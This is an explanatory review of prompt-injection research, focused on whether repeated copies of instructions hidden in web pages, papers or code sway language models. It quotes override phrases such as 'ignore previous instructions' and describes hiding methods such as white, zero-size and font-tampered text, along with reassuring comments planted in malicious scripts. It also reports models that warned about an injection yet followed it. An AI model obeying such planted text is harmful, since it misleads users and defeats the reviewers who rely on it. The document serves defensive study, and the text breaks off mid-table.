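# Why repeated instructions in untrusted text can sway language models

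## Prompt injection and how a language model reads repeated text

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a language model, a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. The attacker puts instructions in material that the model should treat only as data, and the model follows them instead of, or in addition to, the user's request.

Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise a web page that reviews hiking boots. Between the paragraphs, in white text on a white background, the page's owner has written a line telling any AI to ignore its previous instructions and send the user to a particular shop. The line appears four times. Human visitors don't see it, but the assistant works from the page's text, so it receives all four copies along with the review. It may still produce an honest summary, or it may recommend the shop. Researchers have studied whether prompt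 injection works at all much more than the narrower question of whether four copies make that recommendation more likely than one copy would.

In March 2026 Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a scam page for "military glasses" that contained 24 injection attempts, all meant to make automated ad checkers approve the ad. Some were in zero-size text, some were placed far off-screen, some were in code that a browser unpacks later, and some repeated the command in French, Chinese, Russian and Hebrew. Unit 42 says the attacker used so many in case a filter caught most of them but missed one. The number therefore isn't evidence that the attacker expected 24 commands would sway a model more than one. Unit 42 also knew of no confirmed case in which such a page had fooled an ad checker in actual use.

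### Instructions, data and roles

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) formally defines the attack. An application sends the model a prompt *s* ⊕ *x*, where *s* is the task instruction, *x* is the data, and ⊕ joins two pieces of text end to end. The attacker can change *x* but not *s*. In the simplest version, the attacker appends an instruction *s′* and data *x′* for a different task, so the model receives *s* ⊕ *x* ⊕ *s′* ⊕ *x′*. The attack succeeds if the model performs the injected task instead of the intended one. In the paper's example, a hiring tool asks whether an applicant has three years of experience with a certain programming library, and the applicant adds a line to the résumé telling the model to ignore previous instructions and print "yes".

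In this notation, a repeated injection appends *s′* ⊕ *x′* several times. Liu and colleagues benchmarked five ways of building the altered data, none of which adds a second copy of *s′* ⊕ *x′*. The five include inserting special characters, a command to ignore what came before, and a fake answer suggesting that the original task is complete.

The résumé and the boot review are both untrusted text, as are emails and web search results. Untrusted text is any content in the model's input that neither the developer nor the user wrote as an instruction. Security researchers call an attack through such content indirect prompt injection, as opposed to direct injection, where the attacker types into the application.

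Chat models receive their input in sections, each labelled with a role that names its source. The system role holds the developer's standing instructions, the user role holds the person's request, the tool role holds results such as search listings or downloaded pages, and the assistant role holds the model's own earlier replies. Developers intend the role to determine how much authority the text has, so a command inside a tool result should have none. But the labels are part of the same sequence as the text, and a model has to learn in training how to treat them. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, say the weakness arises because many applications put the developer's instructions and third-party text into a single context, with no reliable way to keep the two apart.

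The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the injected text asks. In *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023) had people judge 800 attacks on four models for whether the model strayed from its task and whether the attacker got what they wanted. OPT, an early open model, strayed from its task in 58% of attacks, but the attacker got what they wanted in only 11%. A loose definition of success can therefore include attacks that merely confuse the model. Automatic scoring is also noisy. Simple programmed checks and a GPT-4 judge disagreed on about 39% of the outputs that the study scored with both.

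### How a transformer processes its input

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Four copies of a sentence become four nearly identical sequences of tokens.

These lists of numbers then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. In each layer, components called attention heads add information from other tokens to each token's list, and a further step reworks each list separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process, producing a summary one token at a time.

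An attention head works by scoring. For the token under computation, it assigns a score *s* to every token it may draw on, and a function called the softmax converts the scores into weights:

*wⱼ* = exp(*sⱼ*) / Σₖ exp(*sₖ*)

The exponential makes every weight positive, and dividing by the total makes the weights sum to one. The head then uses these weights to average the tokens' contributions. Because the weights always sum to one, giving more attention to some text leaves less for the rest.

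If the exponentials for the boot review and the user's request add up to 9 for one head, and those for a single hidden line add up to 1, the line gets a tenth of the head's attention. With four copies at the same scores, the injected text gets 4/13, or about 31%, while each copy's share falls to about 8%. Each added copy takes attention from the other copies as well as from the review. Real scores change as copies accumulate, but *When More Becomes Less* (Wang, 2026) found the same general pattern with repeated single words in ordinary left-to-right models, where attention to each copy fell while the total for the block grew. More attention to the injected text doesn't necessarily make the model obey it, because the outcome also depends on what the head passes on and what later layers do with it.

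Some attention heads, known as induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it.

Most language models also apply a causal mask, which gives every later token a weight of zero, so a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The model therefore processes the first hidden line on the boot page without any information from the text below it. The second hidden line can draw on all of the first, and the fourth can draw on the other three and most of the review. The copies can draw on the user's request only if it comes before the page. The position where the summary begins can draw on all the text before it, including the request and the whole page.

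The mask measurably affects how models handle harmless prompts. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) sent each question twice in the same prompt to seven commercial models on seven sets of problems. One task listed fifty names and then asked for the 25th. When the prompt appears once, the model processes the names before the question. When it is repeated, the second copy of the names comes after the first copy of the question. Repetition raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on this task from 21% to 97%. Across all the tests without step-by-step reasoning, repetition gave a significant gain in 47 of 70 comparisons and a significant loss in none. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so extra length was not the reason. The benefit almost vanished when the models were asked to reason step by step (5 gains,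 1 loss, 22 ties), which the researchers attribute to models already restating the question as they reason.

*PARTREP* (2026), a paper on choosing which parts of a prompt to repeat, describes the later copy of a token as an "echo" that can attend back over the full context. The second copy therefore adds emphasis and also lets the network process the same words with more information. It is unclear how far this applies to injections, because Leviathan and colleagues repeated the entire prompt, including the user's question, whereas only the attacker's line is repeated on the boot page.

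### Four things called repetition

Writers on prompt injection use "repetition" for several arrangements of text that a model may well process differently.

- Verbatim copies in one passage are word-for-word duplicates within a single document. The survey by Khodayari and colleagues contains a likely example: one site had 1,262 instances of a command to send the user to another address, spread over 359 pages, or about three and a half per page. The survey grouped near-identical wordings together, so some of these may differ by a word or two.
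- Paraphrases make the same demand in different words, or in different languages, as on the scam page.
- Copies across documents occur when several pages or emails carry the same instruction. Khodayari and colleagues found one command, to return a fixed piece of text indefinitely, on 1,018 different hosts. An assistant that gathered several of those pages would meet the command under several addresses, as if from separate sources.
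- Many worked examples of one behaviour can steer a model with no command at all. In one such attack the developer has asked for translations into Spanish. The attacker supplies two finished examples that go from Spanish into English and leaves a third open, and the model may continue the pattern.

There is already some reason to distinguish verbatim copies from rewordings. When Wang replaced a block of thirty copies of a word with related filler words, the models assigned much more probability to the word's synonyms and much less to the word itself. Exact duplication and similarity of meaning had different effects in this test, though it used single nouns rather than instructions.

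An attacker can also repeat an attack across separate inputs. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest in which more than 2,800 people tried to make three models print a forbidden phrase or reveal a hidden key. In the contest's practice area, 7.7% of prompts worked. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have a 55% chance of at least one success, and thirty would have a 91% chance. Contestants beat nine of the ten challenges within the first few days. They also learned from their failures, so the formula understates the effect of persistence. However, each attempt was a new input that did not include the earlier ones, so these results don't show how a model handles four copies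 of an instruction at once.

### Where the idea comes from

Rao and colleagues listed "instruction repetition" as an attack type in 2023. They sorted attacks by the level of language they exploit, from spelling up to social context, and put repetition at the social end. They describe an attacker who sends the same instruction several times to appear to be pleading or insisting. In their example, though, the attacker mixes paraphrase with persuasion and never repeats a sentence, telling the model that it can do the task, that the attacker really needs it done, and that doing it would be helpful.

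They charted success by attack type, not by number of copies. Their figure for instruction repetition also depended heavily on the scoring method, rising significantly once they corrected the GPT-4 judge's verdicts against human ones.

Schulhoff and colleagues included the category in a list of 29 techniques, noted that the repeats may come "in multiple ways", and gave a similar three-sentence example. They did not measure the effect of adding copies either. They did find that "please" was among the fifty most common words in the contest but was significantly less frequent in successful prompts, which casts doubt on the idea that pleading is what works. This is a correlation across very different prompts, and it does not show whether plain duplication helps.

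### Injections on the public web

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for known injection phrases and reviewed the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion addresses, or roughly eight pages in a million. The true number is probably higher, since the search could miss disguised wordings and other languages. After the researchers added injections found through two other search services, 54 reused templates accounted for 95% of all cases. Google scanned successive editions of the same archive and reported in April 2026 that malicious injections had risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though most were unsophisticated.

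Counts of prompt injections depend heavily on what qualifies as one. About half of the injections in the combined survey were in HTTP headers, the lines that a server sends ahead of a page, and Khodayari and colleagues counted every match there as genuine. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), a scan of 217 million web responses that the security company Signals Corps published in October, found 7,959 sites sending headers aimed at AI agents but only 30 injection attempts.

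Most of these injections fail. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise 100 pages, one for each of 100 distinct injections in their collection. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs when they received the page as plain text, and in 1.1% when they received it with its HTML markup, which preserves signs that a passage is hidden. The rate for small models on plain text reached 8%. In six cases, a model warned about the injection but still followed it. The results do not separate pages with a single copy of an injection from pages with several.

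## What happens to attack success when an injection is repeated

Few researchers have measured how attack success changes with the number of copies of an injection. With more copies, it has risen, stayed flat or fallen, depending on the system and the attacker's goal.

### Copy counts in models that write text

Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, hid instructions in web pages and PDF files by tampering with the font, so that a person saw ordinary text while the model received the attacker's words. The instructions were meant to get a company slogan or a political view into the assistant's answer. The attack worked 10% of the time with one hidden copy and as much as 50% of the time with more copies. This is about the increase we would expect if each copy were an independent attempt with a 10% chance of success, since seven such attempts give a 52% chance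 of at least one success.

The evidence for this rise is weak. The confidence interval widened as the number of copies grew, and the sample was probably small. In the same paper's test of where to place the injection, every success rate was a multiple of 10%, which would be consistent with ten trials per condition. If the test of repetition used about as many, a gap as large as the one between one success and five would appear about 14% of the time even if repetition had no effect.

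Four of the same researchers later found that repetition had little effect in a much larger sample. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) used the font trick on 1,441 conference papers and had GPT-5-mini review them. The hidden text told the model to ignore its earlier instructions and write a positive review with no negatives. The average rating was 6.86 out of 10 without the hidden text and 7.21 with it. When the researchers inserted the instruction three, five, seven and nine times, the averages were 7.29, 7.27, 7.26 and 7.25, and the numbers of papers rated 8 were 928, 935, 908 and 909. With 1,441 papers, differences of that size are within sampling error.

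More copies still had room to raise the ratings, because more than a third of the papers scored below 8 even with nine copies. An 8 was close to the top score in practice, since this instruction never produced a 10. A stronger objection than a rating ceiling is that the series starts at three copies and could miss a jump between one and three. Any such jump was probably small, because 903 papers scored 8 with a single copy at the top of the first page, only 25 fewer than with three copies.

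Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model either accepts an injection or rejects it, so further copies have no effect. In their other tests, wording mattered much more than repetition. When three copies of a different instruction called for a score of 10 out of 10, GPT-5-mini gave that score in 30% of reviews, and the older GPT-4o-mini did so in nearly 57%.

*TracLLM* (2025) describes a tool for finding which passages of a long input caused a model's output. To test it, the researchers took 100 documents, averaging about 11,000 words, and inserted copies of an instruction to give a particular wrong answer to the user's question at random places. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave the wrong answer for 77 of the documents with three copies and 79 with ten. Like the peer-review study, *TracLLM* gives no figure for one copy.

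The tool's tests also give a clue about why the rate levelled off. With five copies in a document, the researchers tried to locate them in two ways. First, they gave the model each passage alone and measured how likely the wrong answer became. About 94% of the passages this method picked out contained the injection. Second, they removed one passage at a time from the full document and measured how far the probability of the wrong answer fell. Only 17% of the passages picked out this way contained the injection. A single copy was usually enough to produce the wrong answer, so deleting one made little difference while four remained. The extra copies were mostly redundant, at least for this instruction, which already worked most of the time.

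That could explain both the rise from 10% and the flat result at 77%, since extra copies may help most when a single copy usually fails. It doesn't explain the result for GPT-5-mini, where attack success could have risen but didn't. The models and the attackers' goals (a slogan, a higher rating, a wrong answer) also differed.

### A decision model in which success fell

Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, tested a more regular series of one, two, four and eight copies of the same sentence. They used Laya, an open model that chooses from a list instead of writing. A developer gives it a text, a question and some named options, and it returns a probability for each. A company might use such a model to decide which department should receive a customer's email. The attacker controls part of the text and wants a particular wrong option to receive the highest probability.

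The repeated sentence was a forged reply, written as if the assistant had already chosen the attacker's option as its final answer. Khan and P counted successes only among items the model got right without an attack. They used two versions of Laya, the public release and one they had fine-tuned (trained further) on 2,818 examples.

| Copies | Released model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 30% |
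| 2 | 49% | 25% |
| 4 | 43% | 21% |
| 8 | 44% | 18% |

Attack success fell in both versions as the number of copies increased, although the researchers had predicted it would rise. The fall is clearer in the fine-tuned model, where success declined at every step, by 12 points in total. In the released model it fell by 7 points, and each figure is uncertain by about 5 points either way.

The fall is also odd given how the released model responded to other injections. A command that named no option worked on only 5% of items, barely more often than an unrelated word did. A sentence stating that the answer was definitely *not* the attacker's option worked on 32%. The model seemed to match words in the text to the names of the options, in which case eight mentions should have swayed it more than one. Khan and P suggest that the repeated sentence may have looked less like content and more like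 noise, but they did not test this.

Position can't easily explain the fall. The researchers added the copies after the text, so there was always one at the very end, which was the best place for a single copy in both versions. In the released model, a single copy succeeded on 51% of items at the end, 46% in the middle and 35% at the start.

Length is harder to rule out. In a separate test, the fine-tuned model lost about 17% of its right answers when 100 words of neutral boilerplate were added after the text. Extra words with no message can therefore change what Laya chooses. Eight copies of a short sentence add fewer than 100 words, but the copy series had no condition with filler of the same length to test whether this smaller addition also has an effect.

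The fine-tuned model was trained on 2,818 examples that the released model wasn't, including 109 written injections. Going from one copy of an injection to eight lowered the attack success rate by 40% in relative terms for the fine-tuned model and 14% for the released model. Training on injections may make a model discount repeated ones more heavily, but this comparison can't separate the effect of those 109 examples from that of the rest.

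We can't assume these numbers hold for chatbots. Laya doesn't generate text, so it can't start obeying an instruction and then continue. Its context window is 512 tokens, or under 400 words of English, while an assistant's may fit a whole report. Laya is also an encoder, a kind of transformer in which each token can draw on the text before and after it, so the first copy of an injection can draw on later copies, which it couldn't do in a left-to-right model. Khan and P make no claim about models that generate text.

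### Reassuring comments in malicious code

The widest range of copy counts comes from Cloudflare (2026), a company that runs network services and hosts customers' small programs. In March 2026 its threat researchers found a script containing thousands of lines of repetitive notices to AI code reviewers, in several languages, stating that the code was legitimate and harmless. They then took 100 scripts they knew were malicious or abusive, scattered between 1 and 1,000 such comments through each, and had seven models classify each script. A drop in detection means the attack worked. Cloudflare identifies the models only by tier, calling the flagship systems "frontier" and the cheaper, faster ones "non-frontier".

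| Model | No comments | 20 comments | 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Non-frontier 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Non-frontier 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Non-frontier 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Non-frontier 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |

Most of the attack's success came from one model, Non-frontier 1, which flagged 90% of the scripts without comments, 67% with twenty, and only slightly more than that with 1,000. Non-frontier 3 dropped a few points. The other five all flagged more scripts with 1,000 comments than with none. Average detection across the seven models was 68% with no comments, 67% with twenty and 75% with 1,000, so an attacker who didn't know which model would read the script would have gained almost nothing from twenty comments and been caught more often with 1,000.

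Cloudflare calls the rise at high volume a "repetition alarm". That is an interpretation of the verdicts, because the researchers did not look inside the models. At 1,000 comments, two of the frontier models also sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict in the required format. A security system that blocks scripts only after a clear verdict could then let the script through, even though the comments had not swayed the model.

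Unlike a typical injection, the comments are claims more than commands. They state that the file is safe and leave the model to draw the conclusion. Repeating such a claim a thousand times may well affect a model differently from repeating a command to print a link as many times.

Cloudflare reports a "bypass zone" where comments make up less than 1% of a file. Models detected only 53% of the malicious scripts in that zone, compared with 67% when there were no comments and about 98% when comments made up more than 25% of the file. The company concludes that a small proportion of comments works best for attackers, while a large one makes the attack easier to detect.

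The trouble is that the share of a file taken up by comments depends on the size of the file. Suppose each comment is 500 characters long. Twenty of them make up about 0.3% of a 3-megabyte script and about 17% of a 50-kilobyte one. The group below 1% will therefore contain a lot of big files, and the models did badly on big files anyway:

| File size | Scripts | No comments | 1 comment | 20 comments |
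|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Without comments, the models caught 17.6% of the scripts over 3 MB and about 91% of the rest. If big files supplied half of the verdicts in the under-1% group, detection there would be about 54% even if the comments had no effect. Big files were a third of the collection, but a half is quite plausible because they stay under 1% at comment counts that push small files above it. Similarly, a file that is more than a quarter comments is usually small, and the models caught nearly all the small files without comments.

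Comparing files of similar size is fairer, and it shows a much smaller effect than the 14-point gap that the bypass zone suggests. Among scripts over 3 MB, twenty comments lowered detection by about 5 points, or roughly a dozen verdicts out of 230, which may be a real effect. Among scripts under 100 KB, detection rose by about 5 points.

The researchers also had to shorten 47 of the scripts to fit the models' size limits, which ranged from 376 KB to 2.8 MB, so the seven models did not judge quite the same files. Non-frontier 1, the model that the comments fooled, had the smallest limit, but twenty comments would displace very little code, so shortening probably doesn't explain its drop.

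### Injections with repetition in the wording

Some of the evidence that repetition helps comes from attacks that restate a demand within one passage. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared twelve instructions by writing them onto photographs and giving the photographs to GPT-4-turbo. The one they describe as based on repetition succeeded every time. It tells the model four times, in slightly different words, to say "XXX", and in between tells it to forget the image and add no commentary.

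One of the other instructions got the same score, and the remaining ten ranged from 73% to 96%. All twelve differed in wording and length, so we can't tell from the score whether repetition was the reason. The test was also easy for the attacker because the model received a picture with no question. The injection had to compete only with the model's habit of describing what it is shown, rather than with a user's request.

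The repetitive instruction held up best when the researchers shrank the lettering. This benefit may be peculiar to images, because a model that misreads part of a faint, tiny sentence can still pick up the demand from the next one, while a model that receives plain text gets every word intact. When the lettering blended into the background, repetition alone worked 41% of the time. Adding a phrase that told the model to ignore the particular objects in the photo raised this to 64%.

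*This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Wharton School's generative AI group, compared short and long injections in a much larger experiment of about 40,000 trials. Models graded student essays and research papers out of 10. The short injection was one sentence asking for full points. The long one was a paragraph that claimed authority over all earlier instructions, demanded a perfect score on every criterion and asked for full points again at the end.

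The verbose injection had more than twice the effect of the concise one on Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 combined, and up to six times the effect on the weaker GPT-4o mini. On average, the two kinds of injection raised grades from the three stronger models by only about 2.6 percentage points, compared with nearly 20 for GPT-4o mini. The verbose injection repeats its demand, but it is also longer, more specific and more commanding, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of repetition. Wanjura and colleagues attribute the verbose injection's greater effect to its length, authority and specificity.

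The length of an injected instruction may affect attack success by itself. In their 2023 benchmark, Liu and colleagues varied the number of tokens in the injected instruction. Length made almost no difference for simple tasks such as judging whether a text was positive or negative, but it could matter for correcting grammar, which is harder and takes more explaining. Instructions of more than about 20 tokens generally worked well. If a longer instruction works because it explains the task better, a verbatim copy shouldn't give the same benefit, since it adds no new explanation.

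Repetition has a more dependable effect on the software that chooses what a model reads. Search systems often use one program, a retriever, to find candidate documents and another, a reranker, to put them in order. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) reports that repeating the words of a user's query inside an irrelevant passage consistently helped the passage fool both. Language models acting as judges of relevance were harder to fool and less predictable, although GPT-4o became slightly easier to fool as the number of injected sentences grew. The planted text contained no commands, but the result suggests that repetition could help an attacker get a page in front of the model, even if the copies have no further effect once the model reads them.

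### Injections that backfire

More copies could also hurt the attacker if a model counts an injection against its source. In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) gave models 40 documents about wireless earbuds, as a search system might, and asked for recommendations. Four covered a little-known product from the brand Edifier. Paeng hid an injection promoting that product in one of the four and counted how often the product appeared in the model's top two recommendations.

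The injection raised the rate at which GPT-4o-mini recommended the product from 17% to 40%. It lowered the rate from 54% to 8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 26% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rate for Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model, hardly changed. Paeng also tried a heavier version, which tripled the length of the document and added hype and false claims of authority to the injection. Opus never recommended the product in 50 trials of this version. When Paeng replaced the document with a review of another brand, Opus still recommended the product 28% of the time, more often than with either version of the injection.

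Because the heavier version was three times as long as the original, Paeng also tested a document about as long as the heavier one, made from ordinary reviews of the product. Recommendations rose by 12 points for Opus and 14 for Sonnet, but neither increase was statistically significant. Extra length therefore doesn't explain why recommendations fell with the heavier version. The tests that varied the number of copies had no such control.

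Paeng did not vary the number of copies, so the link to repetition is an inference. If a model gives a source less weight after detecting an injection in it, each extra copy is another chance for detection, and attack success could fall below the rate with no injection. Another model might comply more as copies are added. An average over both could look flat despite these opposite trends. Cloudflare's average at twenty comments similarly hides a 23-point drop in one model and a 10-point rise in another.

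The penalty doesn't appear in all Claude models, or at least not in every task. In the grading experiment, Wanjura and colleagues found near-zero effects on Claude Opus 4.5 in almost all conditions, with no comparable drop in marks. A model ranking products can easily avoid a suspect source by picking a rival, while a grader has only one essay to assess.

### A test that would isolate repetition

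No published experiment appears to have varied the number of copies of an injected command in a text-generating model, or in an agent that uses tools, while using filler to keep the input length constant. Without that control, a change in attack success might come from the copies or simply from a longer input. This matters a good deal for Xiong and colleagues' rise and for the fall in Laya, but less for a flat result such as Zhu and colleagues', where there is no rise to explain.

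The length of an injection is separate from the length of the text around it. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested injections in long papers, résumés, code reviews and email threads. Against one defence, attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time on three older benchmarks with short inputs, but 78% of the time on LongPIBench. The tasks also differed, but the researchers varied the amount of harmless text directly and found that it affected attack success. They don't know why, but the extra text may dilute whatever signal the defence relies on or change the injection's position relative to the user's instructions.

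Position is a separate problem, because the best place for an injection varies from one experiment to the next:

- In *LongPIBench*, the middle and end of a document beat the front, especially for email summaries and code reviews.
- Xiong and colleagues had the most success at the top of a document and the least at the bottom.
- In Zhu and colleagues' peer reviews, the first and last pages did slightly better than the middle.
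- Gemini 3 Pro was most vulnerable at the beginning and middle of papers in the Wharton experiment, and GPT-4o mini at the end.

Adding copies of an injection at random places in a document also makes it more likely that one lands near the start or end. A single copy lands, on average, halfway through. With nine copies, the first is on average a tenth of the document's length from the start, and the last is equally close to the end. If a model is most easily swayed by text near either end, nine scattered copies will succeed more often than one, even if the model acts on only the best-placed copy.

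A better design would mark out, for example, ten fixed places in each document and fill each with either the injected sentence or a harmless sentence with the same number of tokens. The researcher would vary the number of injections from none to ten and choose their places at random. The total length and layout would stay the same, and across trials the injection would appear in every place at each count above zero. Since neutral text can itself affect a model, as it did with Laya, it would be sensible to try more than one kind of filler. Leviathan and colleagues used full stops as filler when they tested repeated prompts, but a row of full stops would be unusual in an email.

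The effect of spacing needs its own comparison, because eight copies in a block are easy to recognise as a repeated passage, but if they are spread over thirty pages, each might pass for a stray remark. Studies so far have used one arrangement or the other, and nobody seems to have compared the two with the same instruction and model.

A test of repetition needs to compare at least three wordings of the injection: exact copies, paraphrases of the same demand, and a single instruction expanded to the same total length. If only the expanded instruction succeeded more often than one short copy, the likely reason would be the added detail, not repetition. If paraphrases raised the success rate and exact copies didn't, the model might be giving less weight to text it had already processed, or detecting the duplication.

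The test would also have to be fairly large. A researcher needs nearly 400 documents for each number of copies to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in attack success from 50% to 60%. Khodayari and colleagues found that real injections in plain text work 3.9% of the time on average. At that rate, even a doubling would take about 560 documents per number of copies to detect with the same probability. Testing each document with every number of copies would reduce these requirements somewhat. *TracLLM*'s comparison used 100 documents. Among the comparisons of different numbers of copies in text-writing models, only Zhu and colleagues' clearly had a large enough sample, and the smallest number they tested was three.

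## The view that more copies draw more attention

The simplest explanation of why repetition might help an attacker comes from the softmax formula. An attention head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens it can draw on. Each copy of a passage gets a share, so several copies together almost necessarily get more attention than one. Whether the extra attention makes a model more likely to obey has to be tested by experiment, and there is much less evidence on that.

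### How attention share grows with the number of copies

Take one attention head and one position, such as the point where the model begins its summary of the boot review. Let *A* be the sum of the exponentials for the tokens of one hidden line, and *B* the sum for all the other text. The line's attention share, the fraction of the head's attention that falls on it, is

*p* = *A* / (*A* + *B*)

If the page holds *n* copies and each gets the same scores, the copies contribute *nA* and the other text still contributes *B*. Dividing the top and bottom by *A* + *B* gives the copies' joint share:

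*nA* / (*nA* + *B*) = *np* / (*np* + 1 − *p*)

If one copy gets 5% of a head's attention, two copies get 9.5%, four get about 17% and eight get about 30%. Heads that start from a very different share gain by different amounts:

| Share of one copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 17.4% | 29.6% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 80.0% | 88.9% |

The pattern is easier to see in odds, the share divided by what remains. One copy has odds of *A*/*B* and *n* copies have odds of *nA*/*B*, so repetition multiplies the odds by *n* and adds ln *n* to their logarithm. Each copy adds less than the one before, so the second adds 0.69 to the log-odds and the eighth adds only 0.13. If a head gives one copy 5% of its attention, 19 copies get half and 171 get nine tenths.

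All the other text loses attention by the same factor, 1 + (*n* − 1)*p*. With eight copies and a starting share of 5%, that factor is 1.35, so the user's request keeps 74% of the attention it had, while the command gets almost six times as much as before. Eight copies would therefore not achieve much in such a head if repetition works by drawing attention away from the request, but they could achieve more if it works by strengthening the command.

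### How well the formula fits

The derivation assumes that all copies get equal scores, that the copies don't affect one another, and that the scoring position stays the same as copies accumulate. None of these assumptions is quite true. Many current models use rotary position embedding, which makes each score depend on the distance between two tokens, so identical words at different distances get different scores. After the first layer, the later copies also differ internally from the first, because they have taken in information from it. The scoring position changes too, because it has taken in information from the copies.

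Wang's measurements with repeated single words allow a rough check. They cover ten words and are averaged over the heads in the last layer of each model. As the number of copies rose from 3 to 30, the block's share of attention rose from 11% to 47% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 6% to 29% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 3% to 24% in OLMo-2-7B. These totals equal the average per copy times one less than the number of copies, so they seem to leave one copy out and actually compare 2 copies with 29. For that increase, the formula predicts 64%, 49% and 31%. The block's share grew a great deal in all three models, but less than the formula predicts.

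Some of the shortfall probably comes from averaging over heads. The formula describes single heads, so applying it to an average overstates the growth whenever a few heads account for most of the attention. Suppose one head in five gives a word 30% of its attention and the rest give it none, for an average of 6%. Ten times as many copies would raise that head's share to 81% and the average to 16%, but applying the formula to the average would give 39%.

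The fit was much worse for ModernBERT-large, an encoder, where the block's share stayed between about 9% and 14%. Wang tested only one encoder, so this may be specific to that model. Still, the arithmetic may not carry over to Laya, which is also an encoder.

### Evidence that injections compete for attention

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, gave the best-known evidence that attention is linked to prompt injection. They measured how much attention the last token of a prompt gives to the developer's instruction, because that token has the most direct effect on the start of the answer. When the data contained an injection, certain heads in Llama-3-8B gave much less attention to the instruction and more to the injected command, a shift the researchers called the "distraction effect". They also compared several styles of attack, none of which relied on repeating the command,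 and found that the more often a style succeeded, the less attention remained on the original instruction.

Few attention heads show the effect strongly. Hung and colleagues kept only the heads in which normal and attacked prompts differed by a wide margin. These made up 0.3% of the model's heads, and they separated the two kinds of prompt better than all the heads together. If extra copies sway a model by drawing more attention, they may do so through a tiny part of the network.

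Hung and colleagues also lengthened the harmless data while keeping the instruction the same, and attention on the instruction fell only slightly. Ordinary text therefore seems to get low scores in the relevant heads, so adding more of it draws little attention away from the instruction. A second copy of a command that already gets a high score should draw considerably more. This would explain why copies might have an effect that filler doesn't, although Hung and colleagues didn't test copies.

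The distraction effect is much less reliable in the long inputs that software agents handle. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, applied the same measure to the banking and workplace chat tasks in AgentDojo, which simulates an assistant using tools whose results sometimes contain injections. They scored the measure by the probability that it would rank a random attacked input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 50% is no better than chance. Across five models, the score averaged 97% on short prompts but 57% on AgentDojo. In Qwen2-1.5B, about 42% of heads gave the user's request a larger share of attention during an attack, the opposite of distraction.

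Kawasaki and Lee had only 51 AgentDojo samples, and about a quarter of the attention heads didn't keep a consistent direction when they resampled the data, so the result for any one head is weak evidence. But it looks doubtful that injections generally work by pulling attention away from the user, at least for long tool results.

### What happens when researchers change the attention

Correlations like these can't show that attention causes a model to obey, but an intervention can come closer to showing it. In *IterInject*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 90 AgentDojo cases on Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 64 layers. The injection succeeded in 28 cases, partly succeeded in 30 and failed in 32. Successful injections drew more attention than failed ones, mainly in layers 31 to 47 and in a few attention heads.

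The researchers then ran knockouts, blocking the last token's attention to the injected text and letting the model respond again. Blocking it in layers 31 to 47 reversed 9 of the 28 successful attacks (32%), meaning the model no longer took the action the attacker wanted. Blocking it in earlier layers reversed 4 (14%), and in later layers 3 (11%). The number of blocked layers doesn't explain the difference, since the middle group had five, the early group seven and the late group four.

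This is the most direct evidence that attention to an injection helps it succeed, but it is limited. Chen and colleagues picked the middle layers because attention there had differed most between successful and failed injections, and a gap of nine cases to four could be chance. With the middle layers blocked, 19 of the 28 injections still worked, and the model may have picked up the command in other layers or from other tokens that already carried information from it.

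In a second experiment from the same analysis, more relevant to repetition, Chen and colleagues added a constant *b* to the score of every token in the injected text, in the same five layers. Adding *b* to a score multiplies its exponential by *e*ᵇ, and *n* copies of the text multiply the sum of its exponentials by *n*. A constant of ln *n* therefore imitates the extra attention that *n* copies would draw. Chen and colleagues did not make this comparison, but it follows from the softmax.

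| Constant added | Equivalent copies | Failed injections that then worked | Partial successes that then worked fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 5 of 32 (16%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |
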